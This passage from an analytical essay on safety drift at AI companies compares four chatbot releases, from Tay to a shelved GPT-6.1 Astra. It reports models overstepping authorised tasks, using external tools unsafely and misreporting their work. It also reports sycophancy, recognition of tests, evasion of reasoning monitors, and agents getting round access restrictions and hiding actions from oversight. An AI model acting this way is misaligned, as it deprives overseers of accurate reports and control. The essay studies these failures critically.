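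OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chatted with it before release said that it "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but released it because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the experts.

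The favourable user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training, and OpenAI's user trials included similar ratings among their measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. In Rasmussen's terms, OpenAI was measuring one of the pressures on the model but not how close it was to the limit, because it had no release test for sycophancy. The company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not include their work.

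The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to treat problems with behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the metrics looked good.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant. The model was meant to do complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over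 safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on external tools when this was unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the Journal did not name the evaluations, and describes the shelving as a rare case of a major developer holding back a model for safety reasons. OpenAI had presented the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope, so the new version appears to have lost some of that improvement.

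The fault may have resulted partly from an improvement. According to Mint, Jain said GPT-6.1 was less prone to "model laziness", or slackening when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A persistent model finishes more of its work, but it may also carry on when it should stop and ask. Product teams and customers would notice the extra finished work first. Rasmussen expects this kind of trade-off to push practice towards the safety limit, but on this occasion OpenAI decided against the release.

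OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests. In the quoted passages, OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

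GPT-6.1 had failed on honest reporting, among other things. The quoted passages compare GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6, so it may be a great improvement on the shelved model and still a step back from the last one OpenAI released. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both changes make it harder for testers to see where the limit of safe operation is.

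### Drift, correction or neither?

The table compares the four releases on the same points.

| Release | Early signal | Who saw it | Decision | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | None known | Nobody, as far as is known | Microsoft released it and withdrew it within a day | Microsoft apologised and gave a cause two days after release |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Gupta's complaint, and OpenAI's advice to go more slowly | A support worker saw the complaint; unnamed people at Microsoft received the advice | Microsoft launched it and limited turns ten days later | Microsoft confirmed the trials but did not comment on the complaint |
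| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers felt it was slightly off | The people who decided on the release | OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it within days | OpenAI published two accounts by 2 May |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI gave its reasons, but press reports do not name the evaluations |

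Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day in 2016 but kept Bing Chat running with limits in 2023, which doesn't by itself show drift because the circumstances differed. Tay was an experiment that posted offensive messages publicly, and Microsoft lost little by switching it off. Bing Chat's conversations were private until someone published them, most of its users were apparently getting useful answers, and Microsoft could cap the number of turns instead of shutting it down. Tay's quick withdrawal also doesn't show that Microsoft took more care before releasing it. It is more troubling that Microsoft had received a specific complaint before it launched Bing Chat, while no comparable warning about Tay is known.

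OpenAI's two decisions are better evidence of correction. Seventeen months after it released a model despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI held another back before the public had used it. It did so under heavy commercial pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. People with safety concerns had evidently reached someone who could stop the release, while Gupta's complaint apparently never reached anyone with that power.

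In 2025, OpenAI promised to act on qualitative doubts even when its measurements looked good. The shelving of GPT-6.1 doesn't test that promise, however, because the model had failed on the measurements. If OpenAI stopped a release because experienced testers disliked the model's behaviour and could not yet prove why, that would be evidence that it keeps the promise.

OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons for caution in September 2026. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Days before the shelving, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after another agent got round a restriction on internet access. Altman had also joined calls for a slower pace of development. Rasmussen would probably class all this as a counter-pressure that, like a safety campaign, holds practice back only while it lasts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier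 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

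The stakes with Bing Chat and GPT-6.1 Astra differ too much for a simple comparison of how strictly companies handled them. Rasmussen distinguishes three ways of managing risk according to how bad an accident could be. Companies can control frequent, small accidents by counting them, and medium-sized ones by studying the latest case and improving the design. For very rare accidents with unacceptable consequences, they have to predict the danger, because even the first failure would do too much harm. Microsoft could limit turns after Bing Chat insulted people, and OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, although neither change could undo the distress already caused. An agent that acts on other people's computer systems without permission could do damage that no later update would reverse. Even a company whose attitude to risk had not changed should therefore be more careful with GPT-6.1 Astra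 than with Bing Chat.

Four decisions are also too few to show drift. The imaginary team's changes go towards the limit 60% of the time, while the changes of a team with no drift go either way equally often. Even if all four observed changes went towards the limit, that result would be only about twice as likely for the drifting team (0.6⁴ ÷ 0.5⁴ ≈ 2.1). If two went in each direction, the result would be almost equally likely for both teams. The four releases are also not a random sample, because they are well known only because something went wrong or a company did something rare. The many releases that passed without publicity are missing.

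The series as a whole therefore shows neither drift nor correction. Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI probably became more willing to stop a release, at least when its own measurements showed bad results. Microsoft's two chatbots were very different and seven years apart, so they are not enough to show a trend.

The history of the Deployment Safety Board is a more plausible case of drift, because it concerns one safeguard over roughly a year. Besides the India test, that history includes Altman's reportedly false statement about what the board had approved, and the disputed claim that OpenAI's legal department exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. If all of this is accurate, people at both companies were treating the board's approval as optional. But the India test is the only reasonably well-supported case of a missing review. The board's processes also dated only from 2021, and nobody has published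 evidence that the companies had earlier followed them strictly.

### Can drift explain any accident?

After almost any accident, an investigator can find earlier decisions that saved time or money, arrange them in order and call them drift. The decisions look connected only because the investigator knows the outcome. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT after lukewarm tests. If ChatGPT had threatened people in its first week, that would now look like the result of drift, but it became an enormous success and hardly anyone describes its release that way.

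This objection applies particularly to Rasmussen's theory. He argues that if one trigger had not set off the accident, another very likely would have done so later. Someone who believes in drift can therefore treat years without an accident as luck and an accident as confirmation. Leveson's approach has a related weakness, since after the event one can nearly always name some feedback that would have helped.

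Drift is still a meaningful idea despite this objection, because it should be visible in a company's practice whether or not an accident follows. A researcher could choose the measures first and then apply them to every chatbot that Microsoft released or tested from 2017 to 2023, including those that caused no trouble. Useful measures would be the hours people spent talking to the product before release, the reviews it was supposed to pass and those it did pass, the faults engineers knew about at launch, and the time it took a user's complaint to reach an engineer.

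If Microsoft's pre-release checks stayed steady or became stricter up to February 2023, the company did not drift, however badly the launch went. A better explanation would then be that it used its existing release process on a new kind of model. If the India test was the only missing review in a long run of completed ones, that would suggest a single lapse. To show drift, there would have to be a pattern, such as shrinking test hours or waivers that cited earlier waivers, mostly from before the sudden alarm over ChatGPT.

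Microsoft has not published such records, and the outside evidence is mixed. The cut to the ethics and society team and the dispute over the image generator suggest drift. But Microsoft said it had added responsible AI staff over the years, and it had set up the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. On paper, Microsoft had more safeguards when it launched Bing Chat than when it released Tay. It could still have drifted if its staff were following those safeguards less and less, but one missing approval in India is not enough to show that.
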